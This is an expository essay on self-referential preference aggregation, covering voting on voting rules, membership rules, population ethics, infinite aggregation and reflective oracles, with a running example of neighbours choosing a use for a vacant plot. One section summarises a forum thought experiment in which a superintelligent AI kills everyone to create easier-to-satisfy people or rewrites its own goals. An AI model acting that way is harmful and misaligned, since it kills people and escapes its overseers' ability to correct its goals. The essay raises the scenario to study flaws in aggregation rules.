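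The regress could end here because the rules had narrowed the choice to two options and a majority preferred one of them. With the nineteen voters, it never ends because each of the four rules leads to a different option. So no voter is indifferent between any two rules, and every level repeats the one below.

### Voting on how many votes are needed

In 2000, Californians voted to lower the majority needed to approve school bonds from two thirds to 55%. The proposal received 53.4% of the vote, less than either threshold, but it passed because changing the threshold required only a simple majority. Barbera and Jackson give this as an example of an unstable arrangement in *Choosing How to Choose* (2000), and ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under the rule itself.

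In their model, a group chooses between the status quo and a change, and a rule is a threshold, the number of votes the change needs to pass. A threshold is self-stable if, when the group votes under it, no other threshold gets enough votes to replace it. This test is easier to pass than Koray's, because the existing rule stays in place unless a rival defeats it, and its only rivals are other thresholds.

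Using the threshold to vote on the threshold would be pointless if people already knew whether they wanted the change. If enough people supported the change to meet the threshold, they could pass it directly, and if too few did, they couldn't lower the threshold either. Barbera and Jackson therefore assume that people choose the threshold beforehand, when they know only how likely each person is to favour the change. In their model, everyone wants to end up on the winning side.

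Suppose a group has six keen members, who each have a 99% chance of favouring the change, and four cautious members, who each have a 1% chance. A keen member's ideal threshold is 4. If exactly three people favour the change, they are almost certainly all keen, and each keen member has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If four people favour it, that chance rises to nearly two thirds. A cautious member's ideal threshold is 8, for similar reasons.

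| Current threshold | Who wants a different one | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten, higher | No |
| 4 | Four cautious members, higher | No |
| 5 or 6 | Six keen members, lower; four cautious members, higher | No |
| 7 | Six keen members, lower; four cautious members, higher | Yes |
| 8 | Six keen members, lower | Yes |
| 9 or 10 | All ten, lower | No |

Ordinary majority rule, with a threshold of 6, doesn't survive. It would survive if all the members were equally likely to favour the change, even if they were all very cautious. Whenever such a group divides, each member is more likely to be on the larger side, so everyone wants the larger side to win.

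Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five members each have a 1/2 chance of favouring the change, and their ideal threshold is 2. The fourth has a chance of 3/8 and an ideal threshold of 3, and the fifth has a chance of 3/16 and an ideal threshold of 4. If the threshold is 3, the first three members can lower it to 2. But two votes are then enough to change the threshold, so the fourth and fifth members can raise it back to 3.

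A separate rule for amendments solves this. If the group keeps the threshold at 2 but requires three votes to change it, the two members who want to raise it can't. Barbera and Jackson prove that this works for every group if the threshold is the median of the members' ideal thresholds and an amendment needs at least an ordinary majority. Majority rule is also always self-stable if amending it requires a unanimous vote, although one member can then block any amendment.

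The amendment rule might itself be open to amendment under a third rule. Kultti and Miettinen (2009), in *Stability of Constitutions*, allow any number of levels, with each rule governing changes to the one below. They find that in every stable constitution, the rules from the second level up are roughly the same, so a group gains little by writing more than two rules.

### Voting on one another's weights

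Barbera and Jackson's rules count everyone's vote equally. According to *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim later extended Barbera and Jackson's analysis to rules that give people different weights. In *Democratically Elected Aristocracies* (2002), Heyd and Segal propose that voters choose the weights themselves. Everyone first says how much weight different categories of people should have on a particular issue. Some might give women more say on abortion, and others might give everyone the same. The averages of these opinions become the weights for the vote on that issue.

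We can adapt Heyd and Segal's numerical example to the vacant plot. A fifth of the residents live next to it and want a car park, and everyone else opposes one. Weights must average 1 across the street. All the adjacent residents, and a quarter of the others, think adjacent residents should have a weight of 5 and everyone else 0. The remaining three fifths of the street favour weights of 2.4 and 0.65 respectively. Averaging these opinions gives a weight of 3.44 to each adjacent resident and 0.39 to each of the others. The adjacent residents then have about 69% of the total weight, and the car park wins.

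Holding only one vote, on the car park itself, could have produced the opposite result. If everyone had worked out which side would win under the weights they preferred, and voted for that side, 60% would have voted against the car park.

The voters' opinions about weights must themselves be weighted, and Heyd and Segal count them equally. Their axioms imply this, because they don't let the result depend on who holds which opinion. So the voters never choose the equal weights used in the first round. Heyd and Segal accept that voting can't be "fully reflexive", since people must settle some of the procedure before they can vote.

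We might try to avoid this by looking for weights that reproduce themselves, so that using them to average people's opinions about weights gives the same weights back. Starting from 3.44 and 0.39, another round of averaging gives 4.39 and 0.15. Further rounds approach 5 and 0, the only weights that reproduce themselves. The adjacent residents end up with all the power because they give none to anyone else, much as Alice got her way by refusing to update. If the other residents had also wanted all the weight for themselves, every division of weight between the two groups would have reproduced itself. Counting first-round opinions equally avoids both results.

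Heyd and Segal do find a fixed point when a group votes on several issues. Someone who thinks women have too little weight on one issue may want to give them more on another, so the weights for each issue depend on the weights for the others. If people's opinions vary continuously with these weights, at least one consistent set of weights exists, but there may be more.

### Liking a rule for its own sake

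Induced preferences leave out any opinion about the rules themselves. Koray and Slinko acknowledge this limitation and mention work by Nicolas Houy in which people judge rules only by their intrinsic merits. Someone might object to a dictatorship, for example, even if it would give them what they want. Koray and Slinko suggest that a future theory could combine both kinds of preference.

Even one such opinion can change the result. Suppose one of the three residents who want the garden thinks the Borda count is fairer than plurality, and cares more about fairness than about the plot. The Borda count then beats plurality by 3–2 and picks itself, although nobody has changed their mind about the garden. Koray's theorem therefore shows only that if people see rules just as ways to get particular outcomes, they can't rely on any fair rule to keep choosing itself. It doesn't show that a group whose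 members care about fair procedures must reject every rule except dictatorship.

Power is another reason to prefer one voting rule to another. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) studies societies in which people judge rules by power alone, and finds that only a fairly small family of rules is stable by its definition.

An aggregator that counts opinions about rules must decide how to compare them with opinions about outcomes. Most of these opinions, like most moral views, don't create a circle. The exception is a wish for the group to use whichever rule most of its members support, which leaves a voter with the same ambiguity that Dana faced when her neighbours split 5–5 over closing the street.

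## Who belongs to "all agents"?

The residents need a list of who is a resident before they can vote on anything, even one another's weights. That list can depend on the aggregation if people disagree about who belongs or if the group's choices affect who is there to be counted. The list can also be infinite, in which case a sum over it may have no value.

### Letting the candidates decide

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have to settle who counts as a resident before they decide about the vacant plot. They all agree that Ada does. Ben is only lodging with a friend and doesn't consider himself a resident, but Ada and Cleo think he is one. Cleo has just bought a house at the far end and considers herself a resident, but Ada and Ben disagree.

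Kasher and Rubinstein, in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, study questions of this kind, where J can be any group. One of their examples is Israel's Law of Return, which can't be applied until someone determines who is a Jew. In their model, each person lists the people they consider members, and a rule combines these lists into one. The voters and the options are therefore the same people. Here are four possible rules, each with the option that wins if we then add up the residents' utilities from the first section.

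| Who counts as a resident | Residents | Best option for the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whom everybody lists | Ada | Garden |
| Anyone who lists themselves | Ada, Cleo | Playground |
| Anyone whom a majority lists | Ada, Ben | Garden and car park tie |
| Anyone whom Cleo lists | Ada, Ben, Cleo | Playground |

With only Ada and Ben on the list, the playground comes last, though it wins easily when all three count.

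The second rule is the liberal rule. Kasher and Rubinstein prove that no other rule meets all five of these conditions:

- **Consensus.** Anyone whom everybody lists is a member, and anyone whom nobody lists is not.
- **Symmetry.** If two people's positions in the lists mirror each other, either both are members or neither is.
- **Monotonicity.** A member who gains a supporter stays a member, and a non-member who loses one stays out.
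- **Independence.** Whether someone is a member depends only on who lists them and on which other people are members.
- **The liberal principle.** The group can't be empty if someone lists themselves, and it can't include everyone if someone leaves themselves out.

To see why, suppose some rule excludes Cleo although she lists herself. By monotonicity she would still be out if nobody else listed her, so we can assume nobody does. Suppose the rule then includes Ada but not Ben. Now change the lists so that Ada lists only Ada, Cleo lists only Cleo, and Ben lists nobody. Ben is out, because nobody lists him. Ada and Cleo are in symmetric positions, so the rule must treat them alike, and the liberal principle doesn't allow both to be out, so both are in. But the same people list Cleo as before, and Ada's and Ben's status hasn't changed, so by independence Cleo must still be out, which is a contradiction.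 The same contradiction arises whoever else the rule had included, and a similar argument shows that a rule can't include people who leave themselves out.

Majority rule fails only the liberal principle. If each of the three lists only themselves, nobody has a majority and the group is empty. A method Kasher proposed earlier also fails this principle. It starts with the people whom everybody lists, adds anyone whom at least one member lists, and repeats this until nobody new joins. On our street it starts with Ada, adds Ben because Ada lists him, and stops because Ben lists nobody new. Kasher wanted a method based on fairness alone, and it isn't always fair to let people appoint themselves. A profession, for example, needn't admit everyone who claims to belong to it.

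Kasher's method gives one answer to a circular definition, in which a member is anyone whom some member lists. Three groups fit this definition: nobody, Ada and Ben, or all three people. Cleo qualifies if she is already a member, because she lists herself. The method selects Ada and Ben because of its starting point, which Kasher and Rubinstein admit is hard to justify. If it started with the people who list themselves, it would include Cleo from the beginning and all three would end up as members.

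If a member instead needs the support of more than half the members, only the empty group fits. A group containing only Ada would admit Ben. But Ben doesn't list himself, so once he joins, he has one vote out of two and has to leave. Every other nonempty starting group leads to the same alternation.

### Dictators, oligarchs and more categories

The liberal rule depends on allowing the group to be everyone or no one. Suppose the residents are choosing a committee, and all agree that it should include somebody but not everybody. The liberal rule can then fail, because if each resident lists only themselves, they are all on the committee. Majority rule can fail too. If the three lists are Ada and Ben, Ada and Cleo, and Ben and Cleo, each person has two of the three votes, so all three are on the committee. Kasher and Rubinstein use a 1986 theorem by Rubinstein and Peter Fishburn to show that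 only dictatorships meet this requirement if the rule must also respect consensus and decide each person's membership only by who lists them.

They also consider sorting people into any number of unnamed classes. Suppose Ada puts all three residents in one class, Ben separates Cleo from the other two, and Cleo separates Ada from the other two. Majorities put Ada with Ben and Ben with Cleo, but not Ada with Cleo, which is impossible if each person belongs to exactly one class. Any rule that respects consensus and treats each pair of people separately must be an oligarchy, where two people share a class only if every member of a fixed subgroup puts them together.

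*Self-designation and group allocation* (Craven 2022) extends the liberal result to more than two named categories, as long as there are fewer categories than people. It also weakens several conditions. Symmetry, for instance, has to hold only for people who all put themselves in one category while everyone else puts them in another. The liberal principle becomes "accountability", which requires that if you place yourself in a category and end up elsewhere, somebody else must be in the category you chose. That seems reasonable when a musicians' convention divides its delegates into jazz and blues players, but it is less reasonable when students on a joint project grade one another, because a student could get a distinction that nobody else thought was deserved.

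Being counted by an aggregator is more like the grade, since people have a reason to claim it for the influence it gives them. Craven mentions work by Dov Samet and David Schmeidler that looks for a middle course by asking how much consent people should need from others before their own designation counts.

All of these theorems assume a fixed set of people who submit lists. Cleo's opinion about who is a resident counts before anyone has decided whether she is one. Someone therefore has to decide first who may submit a list, and those who can't submit one, such as animals and people not yet born, can only be candidates.

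### Lists that change over time

*The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, a forum post by Wei Dai, asks what happens when an aggregator must keep choosing while people are born and die. It begins with a question another user asked in 2007: if preference utilitarianism is about making the world match people's preferences, wouldn't it be easier to change the preferences?

Dai imagines a superintelligent AI that scores each possible future by the preferences of the people who exist in it. The AI might kill everyone and create people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade us to like things as they are. On our street, adding three residents who each valued the empty plot at 1 would bring its total to 3, so leaving it empty would score higher than building the playground, which totals 1.9.

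Counting only people who exist when the AI makes its decision would stop this, but the AI's standard would then change whenever the population does. Suppose Dana, as mediator, follows this rule. Today she counts Ada, Ben and Cleo, and chooses the playground. She expects that in ten years Cleo will have moved away and someone with Ben's tastes will have moved in. The totals will then be 1.0 for the garden, 1.4 for the playground and 2.0 for the car park, so she will pave over the playground. Judged by the people she counts today, that would be a mistake, since the car park scores only 1.2 with them. Dana therefore has a reason now to sign a covenant that protects the playground forever.

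Dai's AI would do the same to itself. By its current standard, its best option would be to rewrite its goal so that it permanently counted only the people alive at the time of the rewrite. Its goals would then be stable, but they would be those of the people alive on an arbitrary date.

One reader objected that only a badly programmed AI would do this, because a goal that changes over time is different from a frozen one. Whether that distinction helps depends on what the changing goal is. If today's residents rank the whole future, Dana should sign the covenant. If each year's residents rank only what happens in that year, she has no reason to sign, because the car park will suit the people who live there later. But who lives there later is then part of the outcome again, so Dana could raise her score by filling the street with people who like whatever is there.

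Other readers saw less harm in freezing the list, because people alive today care about future people. Their concern gives later generations some protection, but only as much as the present generation wants them to have. An aggregator who followed Dworkin in discarding external preferences would also remove this protection.

Freezing the list of people also leaves open which of their preferences to use. A reader described a former heroin user who, while addicted, knew that he was failing at school and wasting away, but didn't mind as long as he had the drug. An aggregator that always uses people's current preferences could give everyone something like that drug, while one that uses their preferences from a fixed date would ignore how they grow afterward.

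### Counting past, future and possible people

Dai thought the economist Robin Hanson might have a solution, which was to count everyone who has lived, will live or could have lived. Hanson defended this in the discussion by asking where else we could draw the line. He argued that if we leave out possible people, we may go on to leave out future people, then animals, then people with low IQs or the wrong values, until we count only our friends.

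Hanson thinks of morality as a deal between all these parties, which makes it unclear why the weak should get much. When asked about animals, which can offer little in return, he replied that creatures get weight because they, or others who care about them, have something to offer. A participant pointed out that once an all-powerful AI is running, nobody has anything to offer it. Dai concluded that the weights would then depend on who had helped to build it. So Hanson's deal may give some of the parties on his long list almost no weight.

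If we count all possible preferences equally, they cancel out, because for every possible person who agrees with Ada there is another with exactly the opposite preferences.

| | Garden | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ada's opposite | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To get a ranking, we need to give some possible people more weight than others, and the ranking then depends entirely on the weights we choose. One reader suggested breaking the tie by creating the people whom existing people would like to exist, which leaves the decision to those alive now. Another doubted that anyone could find out what dead or merely possible people want.

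Counting only the people who will actually exist avoids the cancellation, but it makes the result depend on where we set the zero of each person's utility scale. In the first section, adding 10 to Ben's utilities raised every total equally and changed nothing. But suppose Ben will live on the street only if it has a car park. The totals are 1.0 for the garden, 1.4 for the playground and 1.2 for the car park, with Ben counted only in the last. Adding 10 to his utilities raises the car park's total to 11.2, so it wins instead of the playground. The aggregator therefore has to decide what level of utility makes an extra person's presence neutral. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends Harsanyi's theorem to populations whose membership varies. It derives a family of rules, the simplest of which ranks gambles by expected total utility,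 so adding utilities can still be justified if we can agree on the zero.

### Parents and children without end

If there will always be another generation, the weight matrix that records how much people care about one another has infinitely many rows. Unlike a finite matrix, an infinite one can have several different inverses, so the same private utilities can lead to different totals.

Bergstrom shows that the dominant-diagonal condition still works for a countable infinity of people, who can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Shinotsuka (2001), in *Interdependent Utility Functions in an Intergenerational Context*, states the condition formally, with two requirements added to the finite version. The units of utility can't be arbitrarily large or small, and every generation's weights must sum to less than one by at least some fixed margin.

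If the weights can get arbitrarily close to one, utility can be infinite even though every weight is below one. Suppose each generation cares only about the next, with weights of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. If everyone's private utility is 1, later generations add 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on to the first generation's utility. These amounts never fall below 1/2, so their sum is infinite.

Miles Kimball studied families in which people care about both their parents and their children, and Hajime Hori and Sadao Kanaya later extended this to equations that aren't simple sums. If a is the weight on one's parents' utility and b the weight on one's children's, generation t has

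Uₜ = uₜ + aUₜ₋₁ + bUₜ₊₁,

where uₜ is its private utility. Bergstrom's condition holds exactly when a + b is less than 1. To write the solution, let r be the square root of 1 − 4ab. A generation's own private utility then counts 1/r times. Going forward, each generation counts (1 − r)/2a times as much as the one before it. Going back, each counts (1 − r)/2b times as much as the one after it. The table shows how much each private utility contributes for two choices of weights.

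| | Grandparents | Parents | Own | Children | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.3 on both | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 on parents, 0.45 on children | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Because the contributions shrink at a constant rate in each direction, any two generations agree about how to divide things among generations that come after both of them. A mother needn't worry that her daughter will rewrite her plans for the great-grandchildren, the way Dana's later self would have rewritten Dana's. They can still disagree about how to divide things between themselves.

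The limit on the weights is stricter than it was for two people, who only needed the product of their weights to be below one. Suppose people give their parents a weight of 0.1 and their children 1.2. The equations have a sensible solution for any finite number of generations. But each generation of descendants counts about 1.39 times as much as the one before, so the first generation's utility grows without limit as we add generations. If the line has no beginning or end and everyone's private utility is 1, the only solution in which all generations are equally well off gives each of them −3.33. In a finite family we could fix this by measuring each generation's utility in a different unit, but here the units would have to grow or shrink forever.

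Even when the weights are small enough, the equations have extra solutions. With weights of 0.3 on both sides, we can take any solution and add 1 to one generation's utility, 3, 9 and so on to the generations after it, and 1/3, 1/9 and so on to those before it. Every equation still holds. Each generation is happier because its children are happier still, and no private utility accounts for the increase. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, find similar extra terms in their own model and drop them because they don't depend on anyone's private utility. Shinotsuka excludes them by requiring utilities to be bounded, and proves that only one bounded solution exists.

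In Fels and Zeckhauser's model, people care directly about every generation, with weights that shrink with distance. Children and parents each get a weight of da, grandchildren and grandparents da², and so on. If people put no weight on their own total utility, a has to be below 1/(1 + 2d), which again means the weights sum to less than one.

Fels and Zeckhauser also ask whether each generation could treat itself and its children as it treats any other two successive generations, an ideal that goes back to Frank Ramsey. They show that this is impossible in their model, and conclude that caring about other people's total utilities requires some selfishness. That conclusion seems too general, because it holds when people care directly about all later generations but not in Kimball's model, where grandchildren matter only through their parents. There, the table shows the same ratio between successive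 generations throughout.

### Adding up infinitely many people equally

A preference utilitarian would want everyone to count the same, however distant. None of the results above allow this, because infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity unless they are all zero. The problem remains even if people have only private utilities and the aggregator only adds them up. If infinitely many people have a utility of 1 whatever happens, the garden and the car park both have an infinite total, and the utilities of Dana's neighbours don't change it.

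Instead of adding utilities, we could compare outcomes directly using two modest principles. Under strong Pareto, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Under anonymity, which Peter Diamond introduced to this subject in 1965, swapping the utilities of any two people makes no difference. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) recounts that Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical measure of social welfare satisfies both principles over an infinite sequence of generations, even if there are only two possible levels of utility. Complete rankings that satisfy both do exist, but Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) explain that nobody can construct one, so any explicit ranking that satisfies both leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared. An aggregator that needs a verdict on every choice therefore can't use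 such a ranking.

Generations come in a natural order, so we can compare two policies by their totals up to each date. The inhabitants of a multiverse have no such order, which suggests that an aggregator should ignore any rearrangement of them, including one that moves infinitely many people at once. This stronger principle contradicts Pareto. Suppose a row of people is endless in both directions, and everyone to the left of some point has 0 while everyone to the right has 1. If we raise the last person with 0 to 1, someone is better off and nobody is worse off, so the new row is better according to Pareto. But the new row is the old one shifted by one place, so the two are equally good according to the stronger principle.

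One solution is to give distant people less weight, so that the total is finite. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post that surveys these theorems, finds such discounting more reasonable than most philosophers do. Discounting future generations is less objectionable when it reflects only the risk of extinction. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, argue that an unweighted total can then make sense in expectation. If each generation has a 1% chance of being the last, we should expect 100 generations, and later ones count for less only because they may never exist.

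This doesn't help if the multiverse definitely has infinitely many inhabitants. The common weighted sum that Oesterheld recommends to distant agents would need weights with a finite total, so only finitely many agents could have a weight of at least a billionth, or of any other positive amount. The agents' preferences don't determine which agents those should be.

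## Do fixed-point theorems and self-referring computation guarantee an answer?

So far we have looked for consistent answers one rule at a time, by solving an equation or trying every ballot. A fixed-point theorem guarantees a consistent answer for every rule that meets its conditions, so Dana can know that one exists before looking for it. She still has to work out what the rule returns, and this can go wrong if she does it by simulating everyone on the street, including herself.

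### What the theorems require

When Dana counts her own utility at half weight, the gap between any two guesses about it halves each time she applies the rule. For the playground, guesses of 0 and 10 become 1.9 and 6.9. Her rule is therefore a contraction. By Banach's theorem, repeatedly applying a contraction always leads to its only fixed point.

Dana can also work out when to stop. If each round multiplies gaps by at most q, then after k rounds her distance from the answer is at most qᵏ/(1 − q) times the size of her first step. Starting from 0, her first step is 1.9, so after ten rounds she is within 0.004 of the answer. A rule can fail Banach's condition and still have a solution, as happened when Dana counted herself double.

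Brouwer's theorem has weaker conditions but also a weaker conclusion. The rule has to be continuous, meaning its output never jumps, and the output has to stay within the set of allowed inputs. That set must include its edges, be bounded, and contain every mixture of any two of its members. Under these conditions there is at least one fixed point, but there may be many, and updating may not lead to any of them.

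The plain sum doesn't qualify because Dana's totals grow without limit. The residents could cap her utility at 10, which would guarantee a solution, but the only one gives the garden, the playground and the car park 10 each. Those scores come entirely from the cap, so they don't help anyone choose.

Tarski's theorem doesn't need continuity, so it can handle votes. It applies if raising the input never lowers the output, and if every collection of inputs has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. It then guarantees a lowest and a highest fixed point. Suppose Dana's neighbours split 5–5 over closing the street, and we order her possible ballots as no, abstain, yes. Moving her ballot up never makes the result less favourable, so the theorem applies. The lowest fixed point is no and the highest is yes. If her neighbours split 6–4 in favour, both are yes, so yes is the only fixed point.

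With finitely many inputs, we can find the lowest fixed point by starting at the bottom and updating until nothing changes. Starting at the top gives the highest. There may be others in between, such as the group of Ada and Ben when we defined a member as anyone whom some member lists.

### When only yes or no will do

Suppose Dana publishes a recommendation before the vote on closing the street, and wants it to match the result. Of the eleven residents, four will vote yes and four will vote no whatever she recommends. Dana follows her own recommendation, and the remaining two distrust her and vote the other way. If she recommends yes, the proposal fails 5–6, and if she recommends no, it passes 6–5, so neither recommendation matches the result.

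None of the theorems applies here. The rule swaps yes and no, so it reverses their order and doesn't bring them closer together. Brouwer's theorem requires values between yes and no, and there are none here.

Lotteries provide continuity. If Dana draws her recommendation at random and it is yes with probability p, the proposal passes with probability 1 − p, which changes continuously with p. The two probabilities match when p is one half, but each recommendation she draws still turns out to be wrong.

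If a rule turns every ballot on a finite list into a ballot on the same list, there is always a consistent lottery over those ballots, meaning one that the rule leaves unchanged. Dana can find one by starting with any ballot and applying the rule until a ballot repeats, then giving every ballot in that loop the same probability. But the rule has to return a ballot every time, and majority voting doesn't always do so. When six voters' combined preferences formed a cycle, it returned a cycle whatever Dana submitted, and randomising over her ballots can't turn that into a ranking.

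Even with lotteries, the outcome can jump. Suppose Dana gives up her vote and instead publishes the probability that the proposal will pass. The two distrustful residents vote no if her forecast is above 50% and yes if it is below, so the proposal fails 4–6 after a high forecast and passes 6–4 after a low one. If they also vote yes at exactly 50%, no forecast is accurate.

Kakutani's theorem covers such cases by letting a rule have several acceptable outputs for the same input. These outputs must include every mixture of any two of them, and where the rule jumps, they must fill the gap. At a forecast of 50%, we therefore accept any probability of passing, from 0 to 1. The forecast is accurate if the two residents toss a fair coin to decide how both will vote. The theorem proves only that this would be consistent, not that the residents will toss the coin.

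| Theorem | What the rule must do | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banach | Shrink every gap by a fixed proportion | One solution, reached by updating | Dana at half weight |
| Brouwer | Vary continuously within a suitable set | At least one solution | A randomly drawn recommendation |
| Kakutani | Allow enough outputs to fill any jump | At least one solution | A forecast that people react to |
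| Tarski | Never lower the output when the input rises | A lowest and a highest solution | A 5–5 vote |

### Simulating yourself

Now suppose Dana and her neighbours are computer programs, and Dana finds out what the others want by running them. If Ben wants whatever Dana recommends, his program starts by running hers, which runs his, and neither ever finishes. The same happens if Dana counts herself and runs her own program. At half weight, the equation for the playground still has the solution 3.8, but Dana's program never returns a number because it must first run itself to find its own utility.

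*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the same regress between players who simulate one another. It compares the regress to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini thinks about what Westley thinks Vizzini will think, trying to guess which cup Westley has poisoned.

Randomness can sometimes end the regress. Suppose each neighbour's program returns 1 with a probability equal to that neighbour's utility, and 0 otherwise. Dana's program picks one of the four residents at random, runs that person's program and returns the result. If it picks Dana, it starts again, but this happens a quarter of the time, so it finishes after an average of 1⅓ picks. For the playground, it returns 1 with probability 0.63, which is the neighbours' average utility, so Dana's own weight has cancelled out again.

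This works for an average, but Dana sees only a random 0 or 1, not the probability behind it. She can estimate the probability by running the program many times, but no number of runs will show for certain which of two options has the higher average. She needs that comparison if her own preference depends on which option wins.

No program can be the perfect predictor that would solve her problem. Suppose a program could correctly predict whether any other program will return 0 or 1. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and returns the opposite of the prediction, so the prediction is wrong. (Stephen Kleene proved that programs can refer to their own code.) This is called a diagonal argument.

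Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, quote the economist Ken Binmore on what this means for games: a machine can predict the players perfectly, but not while it is also playing. So Dana is better placed as a mediator from another town than as a resident of the street, at least if nobody on the street is trying to predict the mediator.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. An oracle that could predict every ordinary program wouldn't solve Dana's problem, because it couldn't always predict programs that consult it, such as the contrary program. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

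Each question consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle, but it must finish with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for all such questions:

- If M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
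- If M returns 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer 0 or 1, with any probabilities.

The oracle's answers are independent of one another, even when a program asks the same question twice. Another version handles programs that might run forever. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that this oracle behaves as if it had divided the probability of never finishing between the outputs 0 and 1.

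The contrary program queries the oracle on whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If its probability of returning 1 were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would always return 0. If it were below one half, the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer 1 half the time. As with Dana's random recommendation, the program's output still contradicts every answer it gets.

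Small changes to the program give different results.

| What the program does | Possible probabilities of returning 1 |
|---|---|
| Asks about itself with p = 0.5 and returns the opposite | 0.5 |
| Asks about itself with p = 0.3 and returns the opposite | 0.3 |
| Asks about itself with p = 0.5 and returns the answer | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

The last program resembles Dana when her neighbours split 5–5. Different reflective oracles treat it differently, and all of them follow the rules.

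Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists using a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions. They start with two lists of guesses: the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the probability that each program returns 1. They then update both.

For a question about M and p, the oracle's new probability is 1 if the guess for M is above p and 0 if the guess is below p. If the guess equals p, any probability is acceptable, which fills the jump as it did for Dana's forecast.

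The update for a program M covers only its first step. After an ordinary step, another program remains, and M's new probability is the guess for that program. If the step is a coin toss, M's new probability is the average of the guesses for the two programs that could remain. If the step is an oracle call, the average is weighted by the guessed probabilities of the oracle's answers. If M has already finished, its probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output.

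Kakutani's conditions hold, so some pair of lists is consistent with its own update. In that pair, the oracle's answers and the programs' behavior match each other. Because each update covers only the next step, the proof doesn't require running a program inside itself.

### From expected utilities to a recommendation

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that must choose between actions 0 and 1 has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome. It can't always find the expected utilities by simulation, because the simulated world might contain other agents who are simulating it. Instead, it asks about a program that returns 1 with probability

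(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1)/2.

When outcomes are uncertain, the overall probability is the average of this expression. This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore queries the oracle about this program with p = 0.5 and takes the action the oracle returns.

If several agents choose like this, they play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of their game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, each must choose heads half the time. In games with several equilibria, the rules for the oracle don't determine which one the agents play.

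Fallenstein and colleagues don't discuss preference aggregation, but we can apply their method to it. Suppose Dana has to recommend the garden or the playground. Her program picks a resident at random and compares that person's utilities for the two options, as above, with the playground as action 1. It returns 1 with probability 0.2 for Ada, 0.75 for Ben and 1 for Cleo. If Dana leaves herself out, the average is 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and she recommends the playground.

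Suppose Dana also counts herself, with a utility of 1 for whichever option she recommends and 0 for the other. If she recommends the playground with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability (1.95 + x)/4. This is above one half when x is more than 0.05 and below it when x is less. So the oracle could make her always recommend the playground, always recommend the garden, or recommend the playground exactly 5% of the time. If her weight were less than nine tenths of a neighbour's, the only possible outcome would be that she always recommends the playground.

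The oracle is more helpful when someone reacts against the recommendation. Suppose Ben stops caring about parking and instead gets a utility of 1 from whichever option Dana doesn't recommend. If Dana leaves herself out, the playground's average utility is (0.2 + 1 + 1 − x)/3. Neither option is a consistent recommendation, because recommending either one gives the other a higher average. With the oracle, she recommends the playground with probability 0.7, which makes the two averages equal. If she then counts herself, her wish to agree with the recommendation cancels Ben's wish to oppose it, and the playground always wins.

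### Can anyone build the oracle?

No ordinary program can do a reflective oracle's job for every question, even if it may toss coins. Suppose one could. We could then write a second program that simulates the first on all possible sequences of coin tosses, to find how it would answer a question about the second program with p = 0.5. As soon as the second program finds that one answer has a probability of more than a third, it returns the opposite. If it returns 0, the first program should always answer 0, but it answers 1 more than a third of the time. The same contradiction arises if the second program returns 1.

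This argument doesn't rule out a true reflective oracle, because programs can't read its code. A program can repeat the same query many times, but it can never determine with certainty the exact probabilities behind the answers.

Dana may not need the whole oracle for a small group. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if there are finitely many questions, and the programs they refer to ask only those questions a limited number of times, we can find consistent answers by solving an ordinary game. With n questions and at most B calls per program, the game has n(2B + 1) players, each with two possible actions. Four questions with up to three calls per program would need 28 players. Any Nash equilibrium of the game gives a consistent set of answers, though there may be several such sets.

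Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some complete reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that approaches each of the oracle's probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to programs with more than two possible outputs. But nobody can generally tell how close the current guess is, so Dana wouldn't have a stopping rule like the one she gets from Banach's theorem.

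Dana may also have to learn what her neighbours want while they are learning what she will recommend. In Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 model of this kind of mutual learning, players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each initially gives some probability to what the others will actually do. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee, because a player who considers a list of possible strategies may find that the best response to them isn't on the list.

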